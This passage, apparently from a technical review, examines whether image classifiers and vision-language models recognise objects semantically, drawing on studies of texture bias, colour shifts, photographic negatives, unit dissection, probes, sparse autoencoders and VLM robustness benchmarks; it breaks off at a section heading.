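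But a bias towards texture doesn't by itself explain the failure on negatives. A negative keeps an object's outline and surface pattern but swaps light and dark in both. A network that relied on texture would fail only if its texture features, like many edge filters, depended on which parts are light and which are dark.

### Revised estimates of texture bias

Two recent papers dispute the finding on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the conflict pictures favoured texture because it covered the background as well as the object and included colours and bits of outline. They also point out that people answered by clicking on icons showing the outlines of objects, which may have steered them towards shape.

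Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, rather than setting cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces. A six-by-six grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 pictures in 16 categories. The table shows accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

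| Viewer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. Networks trained on satellite and aerial pictures relied more on texture, and those trained on medical pictures relied more on colour.

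A conflict test measures which cue a network follows when cues disagree, while a suppression test measures how well it performs when one cue is weak. A network that could identify objects from either shape or texture alone would lose little accuracy when one was missing, yet it could still follow texture in every conflict. ResNet-50 could therefore favour texture in conflict tests without depending on it in suppression tests.

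The suppression test also suppressed the cues unequally. By the paper's own measures, with almost the same settings, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling the six-by-six grid left about 18% of the shape. The larger drop in accuracy for local shape may therefore partly reflect stronger suppression. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. Even with mild smoothing, the basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy and people lost about 2%, so texture still mattered more to the network than to people.

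Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to reporting only the ratio of shape to texture answers, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same ratio as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When CNNs could choose from all their ImageNet labels, their top answer on the original conflict pictures matched the shape only 4% of the time and the texture 21%. The well-known percentages therefore describe pictures in which the networks recognised rather little.

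Kim and colleagues made new pictures that isolate each cue, using ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as clocks, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries. If the correct label is in place r in the network's ranking of all labels, the picture scores 1/r. The average over pictures is the network's sensitivity to that cue, and

texture preference = texture sensitivity / (texture sensitivity + shape sensitivity).

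ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on the new pictures, compared with 0.77 on the old ones. The preference depends on the choice of categories, since a different set of textures could be easier or harder to recognise. It also doesn't show which cue the network would follow if shape and texture conflicted. The sensitivities are more informative, because they can show that a network uses both cues well. Among 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture.

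The two sides disagree about which general cues matter most, but neither attributes the results to memorised training images. A cue such as local shape is closer than texture to what people use.

### Shifts of hue and swapped colour channels

In their 2018 study of semantic adversarial examples, Hosseini and Poovendran searched for colour shifts that fooled VGG16, a CNN trained on CIFAR-10. For each picture, they changed only the hue on the first try, and on later tries they also changed the saturation (colourfulness) within widening limits. They kept each pixel's value, the highest of its red, green and blue levels, the same.

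The fall in accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7% is a worst-case figure, because one wrong answer in up to 1,000 tries counted as a failure. A single random hue shift fooled the network on just over 14% of pictures. If each shift independently had a 14% chance of fooling the network, 20 tries would be enough to fool it on 95% of pictures. Real shifts of the same picture aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a network that classifies pictures correctly after most colour changes can still score very low under attack. The 5.7% can't be compared with accuracy on negatives, because each picture has only one negative.

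When Hosseini and Poovendran also trained the network on pictures with randomly shifted colours, it scored 69.1% under the same attack and 89.9% on regular pictures. They repeat Jo and Bengio's warning that such training may not teach higher-level features. They didn't test people on the shifted pictures, some of which had large changes in saturation.

The shifts don't isolate colour completely either. Pure yellow and pure blue have the same value, but yellow looks much lighter. In a standard greyscale conversion, yellow becomes about 0.88 and blue about 0.11. Shifting a yellow bird to blue would therefore make it darker than a mid-grey background instead of lighter, much as a negative does.

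Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, tested one fixed colour change instead of searching for the change that reduced accuracy most. They swapped the colour channels, so that green values became red, blue became green and red became blue. They also tested greyscale copies. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on images with normal colours.

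| Dataset | Normal colours | Greyscale | Swapped channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 70.3% | 64.1% | 52.5% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 68.6% | 47.8% | 31.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.1% | 29.9% | 22.9% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 61.4% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| Oxford-Flowers | 92.0% | 16.9% | 9.7% |

Wrong colours did more harm than missing colours in every dataset, especially for birds and flowers. Colour can help to define a species, so relying on it to tell species apart isn't obviously a mistake. People also name objects faster in their usual colours, especially natural objects such as fruit. Burgert and colleagues found that greyscale had a small effect, which is consistent with these results because their 16 categories were broad ones such as "dog" and "truck".

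Singh and colleagues reduced the dependence on colour. They took networks already trained on ImageNet, trained them further with randomly swapped channels and other colour changes, and then trained them on normal colours alone. On birds, these networks scored 71.5% with normal colours and 69.9% with swapped ones, but only 45.4% in greyscale, so they still used colour. Like the CNN that learned from negative letters, they kept their tolerance of the change through a second stage of training that didn't require it. But ImageNet networks trained further on birds without any colour changes reached 77.4% with normal colours, so this tolerance came with lower accuracy on normal colours.

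### Whether negatives change too much

Singh and colleagues chose swapped channels over negatives because they consider a negative too drastic a change for a test of colour. They support this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. For each picture and colour channel, they counted how many pixels had each intensity before and after the change. If P and Q are the two sets of proportions and M is their average, the divergence is

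JS(P, Q) = ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. On STL-10, the average divergence from the training pictures was 0.3 for negatives, 0.1 for swapped channels and 0.06 for greyscale. The order was the same for all six datasets they used.

They are right that a negative alters much more than an object's colour, since it also reverses light and dark. A failure on negatives is therefore poor evidence about colour alone. But the divergence compares only the proportions of light and dark pixels, not their positions. Scrambling all the pixels of a picture would make the object unrecognisable, yet the divergence would be zero. A negative, by contrast, keeps every edge in place.

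Networks can fail even when the divergence is small. The road-sign negatives in the March 2017 test had much the same mix of light and dark as their originals, so the divergence would have been close to zero, but the network still failed on nearly all of them. Singh and colleagues didn't measure accuracy on negatives, so their work doesn't directly test whether divergence predicts failure.

One reply to their objection is that people cope with the same change, so networks should too, however large it is. This reply works for road signs, where people's accuracy hardly fell, but much less well for faces. Jo and Bengio preferred filtered images to negatives partly because people find negatives harder to recognise.

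Human success shows that a negative road sign still contains enough information to identify it. The task therefore has a clear right answer, which Geirhos and colleagues list as a condition for a good test under distribution shift. This doesn't mean that a network should find the answer after training only on regular pictures. Jo and Bengio call it unfair to compare a CNN with people, whose visual experience is far more varied. The 2018 retraining experiments support this point, because once a CNN's training included negatives of the other digits, it could recognise negatives of a digit it had seen only in regular form.

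## Studies of what units inside classifiers respond to

A classifier that mislabels altered images might still represent objects internally, so researchers have looked for units that respond to particular kinds of object. Some units match objects such as aeroplanes and beds, and networks rely on them to recognise certain scenes. But even the most selective units are poor detectors by themselves.

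### Matching units to concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced a way to name the units of a CNN, where a unit means one filter and its responses at every position in a picture. They assembled a collection of pictures with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, they found the response level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They then compared the area above that level, M, with the area L that carries a concept's label:

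IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|.

This ratio, called intersection over union, is 1 when the two areas coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. Each unit takes the name of its best match if the ratio is above 0.04.

That is a low threshold, since two areas of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their pixels. But the 0.5% cut-off limits the ratio. If a concept fills 5% of all positions, the ratio can't exceed 0.1, even if the unit never responds to anything else.

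Colours and textures dominated the early layers, while most units that matched objects and parts were in the last convolutional layer. When people checked the names for AlexNet's units, they accepted 71% of the automatic names for the last-layer units they could interpret, compared with 91% of the names other people had written for those units.

Szegedy and colleagues had found that random combinations of units picked out groups of images as coherent as those picked out by single units. To test this, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them, using a rotation matrix Q. The number of different concepts that the layer matched fell by 80%, so single units do have a special role. But the rotation loses no information. If f(x) is the layer's activity and g is the rest of the network, then

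g(Qᵀ(Q f(x))) = g(f(x)),

so a network with the rotated layer can give exactly the same answers. A network could therefore know as much about objects as AlexNet does without having many units that people can name.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied a similar method to a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit responded to aeroplanes, although the training labels named only scenes, such as "airfield" and "runway". On ImageNet photographs, which the network had not trained on, this unit alone separated aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. It must therefore respond to something that aeroplanes share across photographs, not just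 to particular training pictures.

### Removing units

A unit that responds to an object may have no effect on the network's answers. To find out which units mattered, Bau and colleagues set the output of units to zero, without retraining the network, and measured how well it could still tell each scene from all the others. The four most important units for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

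| Units left in the last convolutional layer | Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes | Accuracy across all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| All but the 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first test and 0.27% in the second. Results for other scenes were similar. Removing a scene's 20 most important units lowered accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

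Removing a unit gives stronger evidence than matching it to a concept, because it shows that the network uses the unit. But it doesn't show exactly what the unit responds to. If a "dog" unit tracked fur, removing it would still make the network worse at recognising dogs. A "snow" unit might respond to any large white surface, and would then probably fail to respond to snow in a negative, where snow is dark.

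Bau and colleagues also examined slight adversarial changes to images, including one that made the network label a ski resort as a bedroom. The change weakened the responses of the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and strengthened those for beds, heads and sofas, so the error was already present in the units that represent objects before the final step assigned a label. Negatives might disrupt these units too, although a negative is a much larger change and is not designed to fool a particular network.

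### How selective the units are

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that common measures make units look more selective than they are. One AlexNet unit seemed to detect monarch butterflies, because they appeared in 59 of the 60 pictures that activated it most. But those 59 were only about 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the test, and 72 other monarchs did not activate the unit at all. At an activation threshold low enough to include most monarchs, about 99% of the pictures above it showed something else.

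That last figure sounds worse than it is, because only about one picture in 580 showed a monarch. A unit that responded to 90% of monarchs and 10% of other pictures would be fairly selective, yet more than 98% of the pictures that activated it would show something else. The missed monarchs are a more serious problem, because the network must use other units to recognise them.

In GoogLeNet and VGG-16, the units that Network Dissection had matched most closely to buses were no more selective. Gale and colleagues also generated images to activate AlexNet's units as strongly as possible and asked people whether the images showed an object. At least 80% of viewers saw an object in the images for 59.3% of the output units, but for less than 5% of the units in the two hidden layers tested.

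Gale and colleagues conclude that these CNNs have no object detectors in their hidden layers, but acknowledge that this depends on how selective a unit must be to count as a detector. Their results suggest that the networks don't have a separate, reliable unit for each kind of object, though they could still recognise objects from the combined activity of many partly selective units.

### Deleting units from networks that memorise

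Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, deleted units to compare networks that had to memorise with networks that did not. They trained an MLP on MNIST, an 11-layer CNN on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, with true labels or with some or all of the labels shuffled. They then set more and more units to zero, in random order, and measured accuracy on the training pictures. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner. The researchers also added random noise to all the units in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and those trained on shuffled labels were again more sensitive.

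Morcos and colleagues describe this as a greater dependence on single directions, where a direction is the activity of one unit or a weighted combination of several. They reason that memorising arbitrary labels takes up more of a network's capacity than learning a general rule, so a random deletion is more likely to damage something the network needs.

The same pattern appeared among networks trained only on true labels. Of 200 CNNs trained on CIFAR-10, the five with the best test accuracy withstood deletion better than the five with the worst. In another set of 192 CNNs trained with various settings, resistance to deletion had a correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

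By this measure, an MLP trained on true MNIST labels does not behave like a memorising network, although such MLPs mislabelled most negative images in the 2018 experiments.

Morcos and colleagues also measured how strongly each unit favoured one class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for its favourite class and μ_rest its average for all the others. Selective units were no more important than others. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was −0.428. Morcos and colleagues suggest that highly selective units may even harm a network, and that studying them may be misleading.

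Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy hides damage to particular classes. When they removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on scenes, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. With 365 classes, the largest drop might be large by chance, but chance wouldn't explain why the affected scenes matched what the unit responded to. The two results are compatible, because removing a unit can badly damage accuracy on a few classes and barely affect the average.

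Batch normalisation made units less selective in the networks of Morcos and colleagues, and reduced the number of concepts that units matched in *Network Dissection*. In the 2018 experiments on negatives, it also helped a CNN recognise negatives of a digit it had seen only in regular form. If it affected that CNN's units in the same way, they became less selective and matched fewer concepts while the CNN got better at recognising negatives. How easily a network's units can be named would then be a poor guide to whether the network ignores polarity.

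### Probing the layers of memorising networks

A probe is a simple model that tries to predict a property of a picture from the activity of one layer. Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019), in *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, trained MLPs with six hidden layers on MNIST, randomising anywhere from none to all of the labels. They then probed each layer for simple properties of the digit's shape, such as its area and perimeter. Probes of the first layer worked equally well however many labels were random, but probes of deeper layers became less accurate as the share of random labels grew.

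Networks that memorise and networks that generalise may therefore process pictures similarly in their early layers and differ mainly in their later ones. This agrees with the earlier finding that random labels hardly change a CNN's first layer.

Graziani and colleagues also probed Inception networks trained on photographs of textures. In an early layer, a network trained entirely on random labels encoded the amount of cyan more accurately than one trained on true labels, with mean squared errors of 0.032 and 0.070. The network trained on true labels encoded orange more accurately, with an error of 0.21 against 0.29. In an untrained network, the errors were in the hundreds of thousands. Training on either true or random labels thus produced a layer from which a probe could predict colour.

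The researchers suggest that memorising networks learn colour and texture because these help group pictures under their random labels. The probes can't confirm this, since they can find information that a network never uses. The probes show that a network can encode simple visual properties accurately while memorising every label, so finding such properties in a network is not evidence that it has learned what objects are.

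### Grouping patches into objects

Recognising an object might also involve representing which parts of a picture belong together. A vision transformer describes each patch of a picture with a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it updates from layer to layer. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether two patches' embeddings, x and y, reveal if the patches belong to the same object. Their probe estimates the probability as

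p = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b),

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe learns the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the number b from photographs with outlined objects, while the transformer stays unchanged.

In the best layer of DINOv2-Large, a self-supervised transformer, the probe classified 90.2% of pairs correctly. Always answering "different" would be correct for 72.6%. Accuracy was 84.2% for a transformer trained on ImageNet labels and 82.9% for CLIP, but only 76.3% for MAE, a transformer trained to fill in missing patches. Since all of these are vision transformers, Li and colleagues conclude that the ability comes from particular kinds of training, not from the architecture alone.

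To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues took the part of each embedding that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches of a picture. The score for outlining separate objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and the error on DINOv2's own training task rose from 0.618 to 0.675. This is better evidence that the network uses the information than the probe's accuracy is, but the shuffled part may carry other information. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between grouping and performance on other tasks.

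Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the grouping signal is mostly local. Two random patches of one object are usually close together, so a probe can score well just by linking neighbours. For patches of the same object at distance d, the probability that the probe linked them followed

P(d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c,

which falls with distance and levels off at c. With DINOv3 on the COCO photographs, it fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart. In a test on another dataset, the probe correctly linked 97.5% of pairs within objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% within those of 64 or more.

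The probe was also 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. A simple comparison of embeddings showed only about half that gap, so similar appearance doesn't fully explain it. Singal concludes that the signal combines nearness with weaker information about class. Li and colleagues had seen a similar mixture in a picture of several red cars, where the middle layers distinguished individual cars but later layers grouped them together. These transformers therefore represent some of what makes a region an object, but don't reliably group the parts of a large object together.

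### Features from sparse autoencoders

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, and a single concept can be spread over many units. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that try to separate these mixtures. They turn a layer's activity x into a long list of features f(x), most of them zero, and then reconstruct x from the list. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x)),

where x̂ is the reconstruction, S is a penalty for active features and λ sets its weight.

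Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, found a feature in CLIP that responded to car accidents, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. The closest feature in DINOv2 did not respond reliably to the same pictures. Crashes have no fixed colour or outline, so the CLIP feature seems to represent something fairly abstract. However, the researchers chose this example by inspecting pictures.

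They also tested features by changing their values, reconstructing the layer's activity and passing it to the part of the system that produces the output. They report that changing features for bird markings altered the predicted species, and that they could suppress "sand" or "grass" in a labelled scene while preserving everything else. Like unit removal, this shows that a feature affects the output.

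Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested more directly what features respond to. They made pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. A genuine "striped belly" feature should switch on when the stripes appear. Autoencoders with more features matched people's labels better, but their matched features tended to respond less reliably to these changes. Some of the extra matches were probably coincidences, since having more features gives more chances of a match.

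In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe a feature from captions of the image patches that activated it most. A language model then used the description to predict the feature's response to other patches. The feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. Standard measures of interpretability did not correlate with this score or with one another. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) notes that it remains hard to establish exactly what sparse features represent.

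### Object units and negatives

Bau and colleagues did not test units on negatives in their 2020 study, but their method would work for this. A negative leaves every object in place, so the labelled areas would still be correct for everything except colours. Colour units should respond differently to negatives, but an aeroplane unit might not. The 2018 pictures of five filters and the later comparison of CNNs with macaques show how polarity affects activity in a layer, but not whether a unit that detects aeroplanes in photographs still detects them in negatives.

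If learning semantics means giving the same label after a harmless change, these studies provide little evidence about whether networks do this for negatives. The aeroplane unit worked on new photographs, so it must tolerate some variation in viewpoint and background, but its response could still depend on whether the image is a positive or a negative.

These studies provide much more evidence about whether a network's internal representations are semantic. The scene classifier trained only on "raw data", in this case pictures and scene labels, yet it developed units that match objects and needed them to recognise scenes. This contradicts the conjecture if "semantics" refers to what a network represents internally, at least for large networks trained on varied photographs. It doesn't show that the small MNIST and road-sign networks of 2017 developed anything similar.

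It is harder to establish whether networks use the same features as people, because neither matching nor removal can distinguish a unit for dogs from a unit for fur. Picture pairs like those of Klotz and colleagues could do so, for instance by showing the same dog before and after it is shaved.

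## Results on large pretrained vision and vision-language models

The networks of 2017 learned from one small collection of regular images. Today's large models learn from hundreds of millions of pictures and handle negatives better. When researchers inverted the pictures in a standard test, nine recent models lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy. But these models' training data may have included negatives. Critics have also changed the charge of memorisation, now more often objecting that large models answer from what an object usually looks like rather than from the picture.

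### Training on more than raw data

Few large models now fit the March 2017 description of networks "merely trained on raw data", which apparently meant pictures and class labels alone. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures collected from the internet (Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell, 2025, *Color in Visual-Language Models*). A vision-language model (VLM) combines an image encoder with a language model, which takes the encoder's output and a written question and produces a written answer.

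Collections of this size very probably include photographic negatives, X-rays, chalk drawings and recoloured pictures, and some of the negatives may be captioned as such. Many training recipes also alter the pictures. AutoAugment, a widely used set of augmentations, includes inversion and solarisation, which inverts only the pixels above a certain brightness. DINO also solarises some of its training pictures.

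Broader training data seem to help with unusual pictures. In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024) compared two CLIP models with two models trained on ImageNet labels. The CLIP models labelled 66% to 67% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, against 85.5% for the others, yet they were more accurate on sketches and artistic renditions of the same classes. The models trained on ImageNet labels did better on most other robustness tests. The CLIP models also made fewer mistakes on several kinds of difficult photograph than their overall accuracy would suggest, which Vishniakov and colleagues attribute to more diverse training data. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the data, because the models were also trained to predict different things.

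*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) offers a similar explanation for VLMs. It presumes, but does not show, that they tolerate many common kinds of image damage because such damage appears often in their training data.

So if a large model recognises a negative, we can't tell whether it generalised from regular images or learned from other negatives. Its success would still be informative if it had seen negatives in training. In the 2018 experiments, a CNN that had trained on the negatives of nine digits recognised new negatives of the tenth, which it could not have done by recalling particular pictures. But success after seeing negatives can't refute the conjecture, which is about networks that have never seen any.

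### Recoloured pictures

*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 VLMs on 493 pictures, each with a question whose answer doesn't depend on colour. Each picture also had nine altered versions, with the hue shifted by 90, 180 or 270 degrees in the whole picture, the object the question was about, or the largest unrelated region. A model succeeded on a picture only if it answered correctly for the original and all nine altered versions.

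Scores ranged from 38.7% for a model with half a billion parameters to 86.2% for InternVL2.5-78B, which has 78 billion. Larger models generally did better, but GPT-4o scored 46.2%, lower than many small open models.

These scores depend on both sensitivity to colour and the ability to answer the question at all. A model that was unaffected by colour but could answer only half the questions would score 50%. A model that answered correctly for 93% of the individual pictures would score about 48% if its errors were independent. GPT-4o's score could reflect either pattern. It rose to 69.9% when the researchers prompted the model to reason step by step. The pictures were the same, so the encoder must have passed on enough information for a correct answer in many of the cases that GPT-4o had failed.

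Shifting the hue leaves black, white and grey unchanged, so even a perfect score on this test would not show that a model can recognise negatives.

### Inverted pictures

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It tested nine open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families, on multiple-choice questions about altered pictures. 869 questions came from MMBench, which tests perception and everyday reasoning, and 532 came from MMMU-Pro, which tests university-level knowledge. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

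| Change to the picture | Loss on MMBench | Loss on MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Mirrored left to right | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Inverted | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Turned upside down by vertical reflection | 10.3 | 4.2 |

On MMBench, the models averaged about 88% with regular pictures, 78% with negatives and 41% with no picture. The pictures added about 47 points, and inversion removed roughly a fifth of that. The nine-layer VGG of August 2017 lost about half its advantage over guessing when it classified CIFAR-10 negatives. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, but the large models clearly don't fail on negatives the way the small networks did.

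Some of the 10-point loss may come from questions about colour rather than from failures of recognition. Liang and colleagues mention that MMBench includes such questions, and inversion changes their right answers. Saxena and colleagues kept the original questions and answers, so a model that correctly named the colour in a negative would lose a mark. Swapping the colour channels also changes the answer to most questions about colour, but it lowered the score by only 3.2 points. Questions about colour therefore probably account for less than half the loss from inversion, and the reversal of light and dark probably accounts for much of the rest.

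Saxena and colleagues conclude that perception depends on absolute colour relationships while reasoning doesn't. But MMMU-Pro is a poor test of this, because its pictures added only 11.9 points to accuracy. Inversion removed about 12% of that gain, compared with 22% of the gain on MMBench, so the two benchmarks differ less than the raw losses suggest. The loss on MMMU-Pro was also only about seven questions out of 532.

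Other changes to the pictures also harmed these models. Turning the pictures upside down did as much harm as reversing their polarity, and the strongest resampling, which distorts fine detail, lowered every model's MMBench score by 26 to 34 points. Solarisation, which partly inverts a picture, lowered scores by 5.6 points at its mildest setting and about 10 at its strongest. Any exposure the models had to inverted or partly inverted pictures had therefore not made them fully invariant to such changes.

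Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of plain negatives on the leading closed models of 2026. The open models above are much smaller, so the strongest systems may do better.

### Knowledge about objects in place of the picture

A model can recognise an object and still describe the picture wrongly. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested VLMs on pictures of familiar things with small changes, such as a puma with a fifth leg, an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe or a chessboard with an extra row. The models had to count the legs, stripes or rows. Two other tasks used altered optical illusions and newly invented grids in which one cell broke the pattern.

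The main experiment tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about the unaltered things correctly. Their accuracy on the altered ones averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched what is usually true, such as a puma having four legs. Vo and colleagues later added other models, including two explicitly trained to count.

| Model | Accuracy across all seven tasks | Accuracy on animal legs | Answers matching the usual fact or pattern |
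|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the first five models | 17.1% | 2.1% | 75.7% |
| Grok-4 | 17.7% | 2.6% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5 | 30.7% | 4.8% | 57.4% |
| Moondream-2B, trained to count | 33.3% | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| Molmo-72B, trained to count | 36.4% | 48.9% | 23.9% |

People working under time limits scored between about 45% and 96%, and could count the animals' legs almost perfectly after two seconds. GPT-5 scored 84.7% on altered chess positions but missed nearly every extra leg. Moondream-2B, a much smaller model, counted most of the legs correctly, so training mattered more than size on this task. Among ordinary open models, the larger ones gave the usual answer more often. Qwen2.5-VL gave it 67.9% of the time with 72 billion parameters and 52.6% with 7 billion.

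This failing differs from the memorisation alleged in 2017, which was meant to explain why networks don't recognise the object at all. A model that reports four legs on a five-legged puma has normally recognised the animal, since otherwise it would have no basis for answering four. It has even shown an invariance in the behavioural sense, because it treats the altered puma as a puma. It gets the number wrong because it applies a general fact, learned from many texts and pictures rather than stored as a particular training image, to a picture that contradicts it.

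The effect of the background supports this account. When Vo and colleagues removed or changed the background, accuracy rose to 38.1% and the share of usual answers fell to 35.1%. With fewer cues to what the object was, the models relied less on what they had learned about it. Printing the subject's name above the picture lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. Telling the models to answer only from what was visible raised it by just 1.9 points.

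Printed words can also distort simpler judgements. Arias and colleagues tested CLIP on colour names printed in a different colour on a white background, such as "red" in blue letters. When asked for the colour of the lettering, CLIP chose the colour named by the word 81.1% of the time and the actual colour only 16.7%. It had evidently learned from its captioned pictures to give more weight to words than to colours. This shortcut doesn't require it to have stored any of those pictures.

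Prior knowledge doesn't explain all the errors in the counting tests. The models scored only 22.4% on the invented grids, which they couldn't have known about in advance. They often gave the number that fit the surrounding cells, so they were following a pattern in the picture. Perfect scores on the unaltered images don't show that the models can count, because someone who knows that pumas have four legs can answer without counting.

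### Where the extra leg gets lost

Vo and colleagues also examined where the error arises in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small VLM. They trained linear probes to tell pictures of four-legged mammals from pictures of five-legged ones.

| Source of the answer | Four or five legs | Four or five rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the image encoder | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Probe of the language model's last layer | 89.1% | 100.0% |
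| The full model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. When an animal had five legs, the model answered "four" 99.4% of the time. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg but the language model overrides this evidence with stored knowledge. The probe of the last layer suggests a slightly different explanation: the information remains available almost to the end, but the model doesn't use it.

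There are two reasons for caution. The researchers made the five-legged animals by editing pictures of normal ones with an image generator, so the probes may have detected traces of the editing as well as the extra leg. The model was also poor at telling four rectangles from five, where prior knowledge could not mislead it, so part of its trouble was with counting. Even so, it did much worse on animals, as one would expect if its knowledge about them interfered.

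If this account is right, a VLM's wrong answer about a picture is weak evidence about what its encoder represents. Shown a negative, a VLM might encode the object correctly and still choose the wrong answer. It might also choose the right answer from knowledge or context alone, as the models must have done for some MMBench questions when they had no picture.

### Counterintuitive scenes

Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, widened the test from counting to scenes that contradict common sense, such as a black banana, a boat in a bathroom or a burning ice cube. Their benchmark, ContraSense, has 4,698 multiple-choice questions, six for each generated picture. The questions cover the objects' kinds, colours, number and relations to each other, and what is odd about the scene.

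A model's score is the share of pictures for which it answers all six questions correctly. GPT-4.1 did best, with 60.0%, while people scored 96.0%. On ordinary pictures GPT-4.1 scored 86.1%, which is 26.1 points higher. The gap was larger for the four open models, between 38 and 45 points.

The strict scoring gives the models lower scores than counting each answer separately would. If errors were independent, GPT-4.1's 60% on the strange pictures would correspond to answering about 92% of individual questions correctly, and its score on ordinary pictures to about 98%. It answered most questions about the strange pictures correctly, but still made roughly three times as many errors on them as on the ordinary ones.

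The comparison with ordinary pictures isn't entirely fair either, because Lin and colleagues had to replace the questions about oddities. One replacement tested common sense, and the models answered it correctly more than 95% of the time on average, even when they were shown random noise instead of the picture. Easier questions may therefore explain some of the gap. The models also favoured certain answer positions regardless of content, which would lower their scores for reasons unrelated to vision.

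A picture of a black banana is closer to the colour tests than a picture of an extra leg. GPT-4.1 scored 58.9% on pictures with an unusual attribute such as colour or material, close to its overall result. Its lowest score was 45.5%, on pictures of objects in an impossible state or with the wrong function. Unusual colours were therefore not especially difficult for it, although the score combines all six questions and doesn't isolate the one about colour.

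Lin and colleagues published their results in 2026 but tested models from 2024 and 2025. The newest models with published scores on the counting test are GPT-5 and Grok-4, both from 2025. There seem to be no results from either test for models released in 2026. The scores show that leading models from 2024 and 2025 had the problem, but not how common it is in current models.

### Accuracy and likeness to primate vision

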